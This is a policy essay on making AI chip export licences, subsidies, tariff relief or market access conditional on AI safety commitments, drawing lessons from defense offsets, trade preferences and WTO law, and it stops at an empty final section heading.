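# Making chip access, subsidies or tariff relief conditional on AI safety: what defense offsets and trade concessions teach

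## How access is traded for promises

Under conditional access, a government grants a company or another country access to something valuable in return for promises about conduct. Arms importers have for decades required foreign weapons firms to invest in the local economy in return for contracts. Rich countries attach conditions to low tariffs, and industrial subsidies usually have conditions too. Since 2024, governments have also attached conditions to AI chips, the specialized processors on which companies train and run large AI models. Such conditions can concern safety. For example, a government might ask a company to test its models for dangerous abilities before release, or to keep thieves from copying the models' weights, which are the numbers that training produces.

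In a hypothetical deal, a state-backed data-center company wants to buy 100,000 AI chips, and the exporting country's government has to license the sale. The government agrees to license four yearly batches of 25,000, and in return the company takes on safety obligations that cost it $60 million a year. The government is the grantor, which controls access and sets the condition. The company is the recipient, which gets access in return for a promise. The chips are the benefit, and the safety work is the obligation. How much the promise means depends on a check, by which the grantor finds out what the company did, and a sanction for doing too little.

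Conditionality means making a benefit depend on the recipient's conduct, either before the benefit starts or while it continues. For example, a grantor could withhold the first 25,000 chips until a company has hired a security team, or later hold back the third batch because the company skipped a model test.

Leverage is what the recipient would lose if the grantor refused or withdrew access, measured against the recipient's next-best alternative. The comparison with the alternative matters a great deal. If another country's chipmaker would supply processors that do four-fifths of the work for the same money, the grantor's leverage is the missing fifth plus the trouble of switching, however large the order. The imagined company's obligations come to $240 million over four years, or $2,400 a chip. It has good reason to sign and comply only if each licensed chip is worth at least that much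 more to it than whatever it could get elsewhere. (It may of course sign for less and hope that nobody looks.)

In an end-use check, inspectors determine whether an exported item is where it should be and whether its holder uses it as promised. For chips, they might visit the data center, count the racks and compare serial numbers with the export papers. They can find missing chips this way, but they learn very little about whether the company tested its models, so a safety deal also needs other checks.

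The simplest sanction is to stop the next batch, but sanctions can also be financial. A clawback is a right to recover a benefit already paid. If the grantor had put $40 million toward the building, a clawback clause would let it demand that money back. A performance bond is money that the recipient deposits in advance and forfeits if it does not perform, say $50 million in a bank in the grantor's country. During a dispute, the company still holds the money under a clawback but not under a bond.

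Additionality is probably the hardest of these ideas to apply. It concerns whether the recipient did something it would not have done without the deal. If the company had already budgeted $45 million of the $60 million for guards, access controls and testing that its own customers insist on, the deal added $15 million of safety work a year. A grantor that announces $60 million is then taking credit for $45 million the company already planned to spend.

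### The life of a defense offset

A defense offset is investment, purchases, technology or other compensation that a buying government requires from a foreign arms seller. The buying government is the grantor, because it controls access to its defense contract, and the arms company is the recipient. In Transparency International's *New report details security risks related to opaque defence contract payments* (2024), Gary Kalman, who directs the anti-corruption group's US arm, compares the practice to telling a car dealership that you will buy only if it helps fund your child's school.

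The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also licenses exports of AI chips, officially defines direct offsets as those related to the weapon being sold and indirect offsets as those that are not (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2011). A fighter-jet seller that has local firms make parts for the jet is providing a direct offset. *Defense Industry Offsets*, a dissertation on US policy (Hobbs, 2025), gives an example of an indirect offset in which an exporter builds a shrimp farm as part of a deal for ground-based radar.

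Many buyers demand offsets only on contracts above a certain size, and Hobbs cites past thresholds as low as $1 million in Brazil and as high as $305 million in India. Bidders respond to the tender by offering offsets along with the weapon, and the buyer weighs the whole package. The buyer has the most leverage at this stage because several firms can often supply similar equipment. *The Policy Context for Military Aerospace Offsets* (Flamm 1999) describes foreign governments playing American contractors off against one another to get technology on the best terms.

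The winning bidder then signs an offset agreement, which normally sets the percentage of the sale that the seller must offset, the acceptable forms of compensation, the duration and any penalties. Hobbs puts the typical obligation at 30 to 100 percent of the contract's value, though some countries have asked for more than 200 percent. Of the 38 new agreements that US firms reported for 2015, 36 carried penalties, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Offsets in Defense Trade Twenty-First Study* (2016). The penalties included liquidated damages (sums the parties fix in advance), increases in the obligation, fees on the unfulfilled part and bank guarantees.

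After signing the agreement, the seller spends years carrying out transactions, which are activities for which it claims credit, such as placing an order with a local machine shop or running a course for engineers. If the buyer accepts the claim, the seller earns an offset credit, the amount by which the transaction reduces its obligation. The credit can exceed the transaction's actual value, because many buyers apply a multiplier to work they especially want. With a multiplier of six, $200,000 of technology earns $1.2 million of credit. The seller has met its obligation when its credits equal the amount it owes. Some countries let a seller save surplus credits for a later sale or sell them to another company.

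The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Offsets in Defense Trade Fourteenth Study* (2009) works through a fictitious case. The nation of Atlantis buys ten fighter jets for $500 million with a 100 percent offset, and the seller, PJD, meets the obligation like this:

| Transaction | Type | Actual value | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology and know-how to repair and maintain the jets | Direct | $30 million | $180 million |
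| Manufacture of jet components by Atlantis firms | Direct | $240 million | $240 million |
| Purchase of marble statues for resale | Indirect | $45 million | $45 million |
| Submarine technology | Indirect | $35 million | $35 million |
| Total | | $350 million | $500 million |

Atlantis may think this a good bargain, since it wanted the repair skills enough to count them six times over. But anyone who hears only that PJD met a 100 percent obligation will assume that Atlantis received $500 million of business, when it received $350 million. The ledger also does not show whether the obligation caused that business, since PJD might have bought the components there anyway. Canada's 2009 rules, which the same study describes, addressed this by crediting work only if it was new and would not have gone to Canada without the obligation.

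Britain is about to introduce offset requirements for large overseas defence purchases. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence contracts to prioritise British jobs and skills* (2026) announced the policy on October 30, and Fox and Lion's *UK Offset Policy Requires Foreign Arms Suppliers to Invest in UK* (2026) summarizes the terms. Overseas purchases of £50 million or more will carry a default obligation of 100 percent of contract value. The supplier signs a separate agreement, settles projects with a new Offset Authority, and must deliver 30 percent of the obligation by year three, 50 percent by year five and all of it by year ten. On a £200 million contract, a supplier exactly on schedule would still owe £100 million after five years, by which time the ministry may well have received the equipment and paid for it. Felstead (2026), in *UK launches offset policy, but how successful will it be?*,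 considers the likely results far from clear. Goodman's *Blissfully Blind* (2024), a study for Transparency International, had already listed the UK among countries with particularly weak ways of ensuring that arms companies meet their offset terms.

### How large the practice is, and whether it pays

American firms must report offset agreements above $5 million to the Commerce Department, along with transactions for which they claim at least $250,000 of credit. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security counted 677 agreements with 45 countries from 1993 to 2008, worth $68.9 billion, or 71 percent of the $97.1 billion in related arms sales. A later bureau study put the running totals through 2015 at 1,050 agreements worth $110.9 billion, or 61 percent of $180.7 billion in sales. For 2009 to 2015 alone, the yearly figures give a share of about 50 percent. The bureau still collects these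 reports. Its *Offsets in Defense Trade* lists a May 2024 report as the latest, and a notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave firms until June 15 to report their 2025 activity.

These totals include only what firms choose to report, and they may be too low. Goodman estimates that US companies took on between $36.5 billion and $52.4 billion of offset obligations in fiscal years 2021 and 2022 through one American arms-sales program. The highest annual total in the official series up to 2015 is $10.4 billion. The figures cover different periods and could both be right, but Goodman also concludes that the department is not collecting every agreement. Goodman cites a forecast by the consulting firm Avascent of $371 billion in new offsets worldwide between 2021 and 2025. Hobbs finds that around 80 countries have explicit offset laws or policies and that as many as 50 more expect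 offsets without a written rule.

Indirect offsets, which are unrelated to the weapon being sold, made up 59 percent of the actual value of US firms' offset transactions from 1993 to 2015. They accounted for about two-thirds of the agreements reported in 2021, according to the World Peace Foundation's *Internationalization in the arms trade*.

The US government has long disapproved of offsets. Congress wrote into law in 1992 that they are "economically inefficient and trade distorting", and barred federal agencies from encouraging them or committing firms to them. The same law lets the president make exceptions, though Hobbs shows that official reports tend to leave this out. The government's attitude may be shifting a little. CTO (2024), a trade newsletter on offsets, reported that two officials from the Pentagon agency for arms sales repeated the old view that December, but that one of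 them also spoke of a new look at the subject. Sellers are more resigned to offsets. Several told the Bureau of Industry and Security that they usually cannot make a sale without them, and that the sales help to support American industry.

Both views can be right, because offsets may waste money overall while each seller still has to offer them to compete with rivals that do. The buyer bears most of the waste. Goodman points out that the purchasing government ultimately pays for the offset, since the company funds it from the sale. Hobbs adds that offsets typically raise a program's price by more than the projects would cost on their own. Before attaching a condition, a government should therefore work out what it would cost to buy what it wants directly.

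### Conditional tariffs and subsidies

A trade preference is a lower tariff or larger quota that a government gives to some countries, often on conditions. If the normal tariff on shirts is 10 percent and a favored country pays nothing, the preference saves $5 million on $50 million of shirts. Under the African Growth and Opportunity Act, the United States has let eligible sub-Saharan countries export many goods duty-free. Eligibility depends partly on the rule of law and human rights. *Trade enforcement, trade preferences saw mixed results in 2022* reports 36 eligible countries, down from 39, and $10.3 billion of duty-free imports from them that year. Burkina Faso lost its eligibility on January 1, 2023, after two military coups in a year, which penalized exporters who had no part in the coups. Countries can also lose a preference despite meeting every condition. A broader American scheme,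 the Generalized System of Preferences, was out of force throughout 2022 because Congress enacted none of the bills to renew it.

The main design choice in a conditional subsidy is when to pay. A government can pay in installments as a factory reaches agreed stages, or pay early and keep the right to take the money back, known as a clawback. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which funds chip factories in the United States, uses a clawback for one of its conditions. The Commerce Department can recover a company's entire award if within ten years the company materially expands its chipmaking in China or another country of concern, with exceptions for older kinds of chip. As with offsets, the grantor can end up paying for the promise it extracted, because a company that finds a condition expensive can ask for a larger subsidy to cover it.

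### What carries over to AI, and what does not

Much of the experience with offsets applies to AI safety conditions. An arms seller with an offset to discharge and a data-center company with safety duties both have years of obligations ahead of them and a strong incentive to choose the cheapest activity the wording allows. In both cases an official must decide what counts, often without knowing what the recipient would have done anyway. The distinction between direct and indirect offsets is also useful here. Securing the data center that houses the 100,000 chips resembles a direct offset. Endowing a university institute for AI safety resembles an indirect one, and might do some good, but it would not make the chips any more secure.

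In an offset the customer makes the demand, whereas in a chip deal it comes from the seller's government, which doesn't buy the chips and usually doesn't own them. The recipient therefore can't pass the cost of compliance on to the grantor, as an arms company can by charging its customer more. But if the grantor stops a batch, a domestic chipmaker loses the sale of 25,000 chips and is likely to object.

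For that reason, the part of the arms trade most like a chip deal is probably the export license. Flamm describes how American officials decided on arms exports case by case, and how their agencies often disagreed. Officials increasingly leaned toward the view that if some other country would sell a capability, the United States might as well sell it. Anyone who wants a safety condition dropped can make the same argument about chips.

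The grantor in a chip deal can keep its leverage for longer than an arms buyer can. An arms buyer's leverage peaks just before it signs, while rival bidders are still competing. Afterward it still has penalty clauses and the seller's hope of future orders, but it may not want to quarrel with the only company that can service its aircraft. Hobbs recounts that in 2015 Lockheed Martin threatened to default on launching military communications satellites, which it had promised South Korea as an offset for F-35 fighters. US agencies mediated, and the company met the obligation in 2020. In the imagined chip deal, the company is still waiting for 75,000 chips after the first delivery, 50,000 after the second and 25,000 after the third. Until the fourth delivery, the grantor can use the remaining chips to insist on performance, provided it is really willing to stop a shipment and the company cannot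 get the chips elsewhere.

The biggest difference between offsets and AI safety conditions is what the grantor gets in return. Offsets bring in jobs, factories and technology. People argue over how to value these, but an auditor can visit a factory and read its payroll. Safety is harder to check because it consists partly of incidents that don't happen, and a year without one is weak evidence. As an invented example, a careless data center might have a 5 percent chance of a serious incident each year, and a careful one a 1 percent chance. Over a four-year deal, the careless one would have an 81 percent chance of avoiding an incident, and the careful one 96 percent. A grantor that initially thought the two equally likely should, after four years without an incident, put the probability that the company is careful at only about 54 percent. The grantor therefore has to count things the company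 does, such as tests and security measures, and it needs separate reasons to believe that they prevent disasters.

One advantage of conditional access in AI, often missing in arms deals, is that it may secure something a government can't easily buy. Atlantis could have paid someone to teach its mechanics, perhaps for less money. But a government that wants its inspectors inside a foreign, state-backed data center has no obvious way to buy that permission, and access to chips may be one of the few things it can offer in exchange.

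## Choosing what to offer: chips, subsidies, tariff relief or market entry

In return for safety promises from a foreign company or country, a government can license exports of AI chips, pay a subsidy (in cash or as cheap computing), lower its tariffs, or let the recipient sell in its market. The table compares these offers. Its last column refers mainly to the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose more than 160 members have accepted limits on how they treat one another's trade.

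| Lever | Worth to the recipient | Who controls it | Speed of withdrawal | Cost to the grantor | What law allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | High if no other supplier comes close | The exporting government, plus allies that make chips and chipmaking tools | Immediate for future batches, impossible for most delivered chips | Lost sales for its own chipmakers | Broad licensing powers at home; WTO rules restrict export bans, with exceptions |
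| Subsidies and cheap computing | The payment, less the cost of complying | The grantor's legislature and treasury | Days for rented computing, possibly years for a clawback | The full amount | Mostly legal, unless the condition is exporting or buying local goods |
| Tariff relief | Large for exporters of goods, small for a company that sells computing | The grantor, within limits set by its courts and legislature | Weeks to months | Lost revenue, and a risk of retaliation if it withdraws the relief | Difficult, since relief for one WTO member normally goes to all |
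| Market entry | High if the market is large | Any government for its own market, but a strong effect needs several large ones | Months, because customers may depend on the product | Less choice and higher prices for its own buyers | Legal if the standard applies evenly and is necessary |

For the imagined data-center company, chips are probably the best main lever, because the company needs them and the grantor can already withhold them. Their main weakness is that the grantor can't recall them after delivery, so it might do well to provide part of the benefit as rented computing instead.

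### Chips

Burga (2025), in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, values 1,700 advanced chips at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. At that price, each batch of 25,000 chips in the imagined deal costs the company $625 million, and safety obligations of $60 million a year add 9.6 percent to that cost.

Refusing a license also has a downside for the grantor. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) argue in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* that current American controls fail to stop key technology from leaking to China and also reduce American firms' incentive to invest.

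Burga's proposal, in a collection called the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, tries to reduce that cost by putting the condition on the chip instead of the buyer. Under the American rules when Burga wrote, a firm in a partly restricted country could import up to 1,700 advanced chips a year without a license. The rules didn't limit the number of such firms, and a smuggler could set up a shell company for a few thousand dollars. Burga would cut the allowance to 200 chips in countries where smuggling is a concern. Firms there could still import 1,700 if the Bureau of Industry and Security had certified that model of chip as highly secure.

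To qualify, a chip would have to let the exporter and the bureau verify its location, or become much less useful after someone moves it or uses it for a forbidden purpose. It would also have to resist tampering, or at least reveal when someone has tampered with it. The location check measures how long a signal takes to travel between the chip and a nearby secure server. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is close to the server. The method locates a chip only to within tens or hundreds of miles, but this is often enough to show that it has left the country.

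The chipmaker has to prove that the features work. In return, it can sell each customer another 1,500 chips a year without a license, worth $37.5 million at Burga's price. Burga cites as precedent a 2016 rule that exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if the holder encrypted it to a strict standard, which all the major American cloud companies now offer to meet. The rule is a good precedent for the incentive, but it was technically easier to meet because good encryption already existed, whereas Burga expects some of the chip features to need years of research. Burga also rules out relying on the features in China or Russia, because a determined state might defeat them.

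In the imagined deal, such features would help the grantor find its chips but, like an end-use check, would show it little about model testing. An order of 25,000 chips is far above Burga's allowance, so the company would need an individual license anyway, and the grantor could write the remaining conditions into that license.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes using control over hardware to build an international regime. Members would regulate their own frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) and share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would coordinate export controls and security rules so that outsiders could not undercut them. Benefit-sharing would compensate members for the burden of regulation, and a member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier chips and software.

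O'Keefe's argument that this could work depends on a concentrated supply chain. The United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 percent of the chip supply chain's value. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. O'Keefe acknowledges that the regime probably works best if private companies do most of the frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. A state-backed company like the one in the imagined deal would therefore fit poorly, because its government would be regulating its own project. A successful independent Chinese chip industry would also seriously weaken the regime unless China joined.

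O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies could join. The Secure Chips Agreement, a related plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), would continue and deepen China's exclusion from the cutting edge. Permanent exclusion may slow a country's AI development, but it gives the country no reason to make that development safer, because meeting the safety conditions would never qualify it for chips.

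### Subsidies, rented computing and public contracts

A grantor offering a subsidy at least knows how much it is paying. It needs to offer the imagined company about $60 million a year, minus whatever the company already planned to spend on safety, which the company has a strong incentive to hide.

O'Keefe's benefit-sharing could take forms other than cash, including subsidized access to AI models, help in adapting them to local needs, or computing capacity reserved for a country's own use. O'Keefe wants recipient countries to have a large say in choosing the benefits, but warns against any that a country could keep after leaving the agreement, such as chips or model weights.

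*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the United States might offer other countries, describes several ways around this problem. The US government could let a country use a model over the internet without handing over the weights, and could end that access at any time. It could provide computing for running existing models but not for training new ones, or deliberately slow the service. It might eventually supply hardware that limits the size of training runs.

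Governments can withdraw this kind of access within days, whereas no grantor could recover 25,000 delivered chips that quickly. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday in June 2026, and it was offline by Friday. Schneider (2026) recounts in *Emergency Pod* that the Commerce Department had sent a private letter restricting foreign access.

But recipients know this too, so computing that a foreign official can cut off by letter is worth less to them than chips in their own country, and the grantor has to offer more of it for the same promise. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. Money or monitored access to a model might persuade an ally to tighten its security. Persuading a country to give up its own advanced AI program may require a share of control over the most advanced American models, or security technology that substantially strengthens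 that country. The United States would be reluctant to give either away and would find it hard to take them back.

The same essay suggests making the offer believable through small reversible steps, outside verification and valuable assets held in escrow, which a country would forfeit if it broke its word. It concedes that these methods could fail if AI gave the leading country so large an advantage that it would lose little by breaking its promises. That risk is distant for a four-year chip deal but serious for any agreement about who gets to build the most advanced systems.

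Some proposals attach security terms to computing partnerships but include few safety requirements. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended that the United States keep working with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia on secure data centers, with safeguards to stop those countries from overtaking the United States in computing. A data center could fully meet that aim even if its operator never tested a model.

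Public contracts work on the same principle. Under an American program called FedRAMP, a cloud service generally has to pass a standard security assessment before federal agencies will use it. A government could similarly require model testing from any company that wants to sell it AI. Its leverage would be the profit the company expects from public customers, which might be large for a domestic AI developer but is zero for a foreign data-center company that has no such contracts.

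### Tariff relief and threats to trade

Tariff relief would help the imagined company only indirectly, because tariffs fall on goods and the company sells computing. Its government might still be interested, since cutting a tariff by 10 percentage points on $600 million of the country's exports would save $60 million a year, the same amount the safety work costs. But the savings would go to makers of shirts and furniture, and partly to their customers abroad, while the company would pay for the safety work. The government would therefore have to compensate the company or order it to comply.

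A grantor can also threaten to make existing trade worse. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, apply this idea to pacing, an agreed limit on how fast countries develop advanced AI. They start from the premise that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. They had earlier proposed a friendlier arrangement, in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), under which both governments would back a single laboratory.

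The threat makes refusing worse for China, but it doesn't make second place more attractive, so it can only work alongside terms that China could live with. The United States loses little if the threat works. But if China refused, the United States would have to stop trade that its own firms and consumers want, or reveal that it had been bluffing. China could also retaliate. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes that China's limits on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, were still in force during the trade dispute of autumn 2025.

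Timing may be an even bigger problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that mutual restraint lasts only while each country has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. Suppose a secret project could gain a decisive lead in six months, while trade penalties took a year to hurt. Even if inspectors caught the project on its first day, the penalties would hurt too late to stop it. The other country would have to rely on restarting its own AI development, and the trade threat would have been useful mainly for getting the agreement signed.

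### Market entry

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whether a country's regulation of civilian AI meets shared standards. Domestic regulators would deal with the companies, so governments should worry less about industrial secrets leaking to foreign inspectors. The model comes from aviation, shipping and finance, where international bodies set standards and countries that fall short can lose business.

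Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips, models and other inputs to them. Trager and colleagues add that a country might have to write these trade bans into its law to keep its own certificate. Normally a government that punishes a rule-breaker bears the losses while everyone else benefits, so each waits for another to act. Under this condition enforcement is the default, and a government that wants to keep trading with an uncertified country has to persuade the others to change the rules or risk its own certificate.

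In one version of the standards, countries would license data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The imagined company would pass that threshold with 4 percent of its first batch. It would then have to account for its chips, protect models from theft and report customers who train frontier systems. At a 20 percent profit on sales, it would need to sell at least $300 million of services a year in the certified markets for entry to cover its $60 million annual cost.

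Trager and colleagues cite encouraging figures from the older regimes. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. In finance, 76 percent of countries complied with international recommendations on money laundering in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. These figures show that countries will join such systems, but they are weaker evidence that certification reduces harm. Aircraft also became much safer for technical reasons, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure how much money laundering the financial rules prevent.

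Enforcement would also be harder for AI. Officials can inspect an aircraft when it lands, but a pump designed with an uncertified model looks the same at the border as any other pump. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical products. An import ban would probably work best on AI services and products that visibly contain AI, which account for much less trade than their general rule would cover.

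They also warn that if one key market left, others might follow and the stronger form of the agreement could collapse. Still, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short account of the plan, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start by agreeing on minimum standards and using their trade policies to draw in the rest.

### Whether grantors and recipients want what the proposals assume

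All these proposals need a grantor that controls access, either alone or with partners who won't undercut it. A partner could undercut the grantor even while charging more for the chips themselves. If a chipmaker in a hypothetical allied country offered the imagined company equally good chips at 5 percent above the licensed price and required no safety work, each chip would cost $26,250, compared with $27,400 for a licensed chip with its obligations included. The company would save $115 million over the whole order by switching.

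Older export-control groups address this with a "no undercut" policy, which stops a buyer refused by one member from buying from another. Such promises depend on goodwill, which American pressure may be weakening. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) reports that policymakers in allied countries were quietly worried about forced technology transfers, for example if Washington pushed ASML to set up in the United States. O'Keefe proposes giving allies formal procedures that restrain the more powerful members. The United States would have to accept those restraints, but it has recently moved toward giving its officials more discretion. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) reports that a November 2026 rule gave the commerce secretary wide freedom to decide which chip buyers need more safeguards.

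The recipient must also value access more than its freedom of action. China is the hardest case. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) claims that China doesn't want the chips Washington has offered. ChinaFile reports that China's internet regulator again told companies not to buy from Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that tighter controls strengthen China's drive for AI capability because they deepen the dependence it wants to escape.

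Yet Burga describes extensive chip smuggling, and Bloomfield and Gordon credit American chips with helping Chinese developers catch up. Chinese companies probably want the chips, while their government wants independence from the seller. This difference is crucial for a grantor because a regulator can forbid a company to accept a deal it wants. With a state-backed recipient, the grantor should find out what the government thinks of dependence before estimating what the chips are worth to the company. Countries with no prospect of making advanced chips have less independence to protect, so they are probably better candidates for this kind of deal.

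There is also good reason to doubt that grantors want safety more than sales. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling certain AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. The president first asked for 20 percent, according to *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman 2026). In the imagined deal, a 15 percent share would bring the grantor's treasury about $94 million on each $625 million batch. A finance ministry might well prefer that to $60 million of safety work whose benefits it can't see or spend.

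Diplomacy also competes with safety. CNAS (2026) found that by the start of that year the administration had in effect paused new competitive measures against China while a trade truce lasted. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* describes how export controls have changed from a narrow security tool into a broader tool of trade policy. In *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity*, Jenkins (2026) complains that the government has relaxed these controls to accommodate business. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* presented Washington as choosing between deal-making with China and strict enforcement, with a middle course more likely than either.

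A recipient will consider all this when deciding how seriously to take a safety condition. The best evidence that the grantor will enforce it would be a past case of the grantor holding up a profitable shipment because of a safety failure. Without one, the recipient may reasonably expect to settle any dispute with money or a concession on something else.

### Whether to keep safety out of trade bargaining

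Some people think the United States and China, at least, should not trade access for safety. In September 2026, as the two countries prepared to resume official talks on AI safety, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) argued for keeping those talks separate from the wider economic contest. In this view, neither country should offer tariff truces or chip access in exchange for promises about risks that cross borders.

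The argument rests on Beijing's suspicion of safety talks, which a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster had warned could become another attempt to contain the country. If American negotiators offer chips, they confirm the suspicion, and Chinese officials will treat each safety request as a move in the trade contest. Thorbecke would aim for less than a grand bargain, with each government learning enough about what the other fears and is doing to stop assuming the worst. Self-interest should then produce most of the progress. MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back* similarly suggests starting by exchanging information about risks, without expecting an agreement yet.

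Events that month supported the point about suspicion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the AI industry to slow down and Washington to stop selling powerful chips to China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports the hostile official response. In the state-run Global Times, Qi (2026) quoted Chinese experts who saw American calls to slow down and to press on as two versions of the same plan to contain China. But the essay asked China to accept restrictions and offered it no chips in return, so its reception shows little about how Beijing would respond to an actual exchange.

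The opposing view is that talks without leverage achieve nothing. American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Two years later, a column in Townhall blamed its failure on a lack of leverage and claimed that the United States now had some. The column still recommended a modest start, with a sentence in a joint statement acknowledging shared risk and a designated official on each side to work out how to coordinate.

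The Geneva example is ambiguous because six months later, in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, a prize essay on US-China cooperation, starts from that accord and contrasts it with a decade of tariffs and export controls that failed to discipline American firms in China. Whether or not the Geneva talks helped, the two governments reached a safety agreement without any known concession on chips or tariffs.

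But keeping the Lima promise required little sacrifice, since neither president was likely to want a machine to decide on nuclear war. Slowing a national AI program or admitting foreign inspectors requires much more, and self-interest may not be enough. It is probably sensible to offer something in return for these larger sacrifices, but to keep information about dangers and accidents outside the bargaining. Both sides benefit from that information immediately, and if it were part of the bargain, a government might stop reporting AI accidents because of a trade dispute over soybeans.

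The objection is also weaker against the imagined deal, because requiring a company to secure the chips it buys and use them responsibly is clearly related to the sale. It would be much more reasonable to suspect plain coercion if the grantor threatened furniture exports from the company's country over a missed model test.

### What trade law allows

Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the basic WTO agreement on goods, an advantage that a country gives one member's goods must normally go to the same goods from every other member. The country must also treat imported goods no worse than domestic ones once they have entered. The GATT prohibits most bans and quotas on both exports and imports, so a chip export ban or a bar on products from uncertified countries usually needs an exception. A separate agreement covers AI services, and a country's duties under it depend partly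 on which sectors it has promised to open.

Tariff relief for a single safe country conflicts with the WTO's rule against discrimination. Free-trade agreements are one exception, but they must cover substantially all trade between the partners. Rich countries may also give developing countries lower tariffs. In 2004, after India complained, the WTO's appeals body ruled against the European Union's extra tariff cuts for countries fighting the drug trade, because the EU had limited them to a closed list of countries without objective criteria for inclusion. The EU now offers extra cuts to vulnerable developing countries that ratify and apply a list of international conventions. A safety-linked tariff scheme would be easier to defend if it followed this model and was open to any eligible developing country that met published standards.

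Governments can also restrict trade to protect human life and health, as long as they don't discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a pretext for protecting their own industries. Such a restriction usually has to pass a necessity test. Trager and colleagues explain that WTO panels weigh how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it and how severely it restricts trade. The panels then ask whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect effective controls based on agreed international standards to pass. The harder part may be showing that the controls are effective. A challenger could argue that testing an AI product directly would protect the public just as well as banning everything from its home country.

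The GATT's security exception lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in particular circumstances, including those involving nuclear materials, trade in arms and military supplies, and "war or other emergency in international relations". WilmerHale's *WTO Issues Groundbreaking Decision on GATT National Security Exception* (2019) reports that Russia was the first member to invoke the exception in a WTO dispute, after Ukraine challenged Russian restrictions on goods in transit.

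Russia won the case, but the panel rejected the argument that a government alone decides when the security exception applies. According to HSF Kramer's *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception* (2019), the United States was the only member to take the opposite position. In 2022, another panel found that the exception didn't justify American tariffs on steel and aluminum. Trager and colleagues are therefore a little optimistic when they quote the exception's broad opening words without the limits that follow. A ban on chips for a rival's army fits the exception fairly well, but a peacetime requirement that a friendly country's data center test its models does not. Defenders of such a requirement would do better to rely on the exception for life and health.

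A government that loses a WTO case may ignore the ruling. In 2019 *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report*, a trade-law commentary, judged it unlikely that the United States would comply with a decision against its metals tariffs, and noted that other countries were already retaliating. The WTO's appeals body has lacked enough members to hear cases since December 2019, so a government can also block a ruling by appealing it. Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* describes the United States as largely alone both in that impasse and in insisting that panels may not review security claims. Retaliation is a more practical limit on a large grantor than the ruling itself, which smaller countries have more reason to care about.

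WTO subsidy rules are more permissive. They prohibit subsidies that depend on exporting or on using domestic goods in place of imports. Governments can generally give other subsidies, but a member whose industry is harmed by one can bring a case or, if the subsidized goods enter its own market, impose an offsetting duty. Requiring a subsidized chip factory to improve its security raises no special problem, but requiring it to buy locally made security equipment could make the subsidy illegal. The rules cover trade in goods, so they mostly don't apply to support for a company that sells only computing services.

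Domestic law can be stricter than WTO rules. The US Constitution prohibits taxes on exports, and the 15 percent chip payment appears to function as one, according to a Lawfare podcast. A safety condition avoids this problem because the company spends the money on its own precautions instead of paying the government. Burga points out that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already authorizes the Bureau of Industry and Security to set conditions for licenses. Tariffs are a less secure lever now that the Supreme Court has limited the president's power to impose some of them. CEPA's *US Chips and China* suggests export controls could regain importance as a result.

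WTO rules restrict offsets in public procurement far more than other conditions. The WTO's *Agreement on Government Procurement* forbids its parties to seek or enforce offsets in the purchases it covers. Under a standard trade agreement clause collected in Law Insider's *Prohibition of Offsets*, a party may not even "take account of" them. Arms buyers can still demand offsets mainly because the procurement agreement has a security exception and many governments never joined. WTO Plurilaterals' *Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA)* lists China as still negotiating to join, and India and Saudi Arabia as observers. *Government Procurement with Strings Attached* describes how the WTO and regional trade agreements control offsets as uneven.

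A safety condition in a public contract is not necessarily an offset. The procurement agreement defines an offset as a condition that encourages local development or improves the buying country's balance of payments, such as through local content, investment or technology licensing. A government that requires every bidder to test its models before deployment is asking for a safer product. If it also requires bidders to run the tests at a new laboratory in the capital, staffed by local engineers, it is probably asking for an offset.

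## What governments have demanded in AI deals so far

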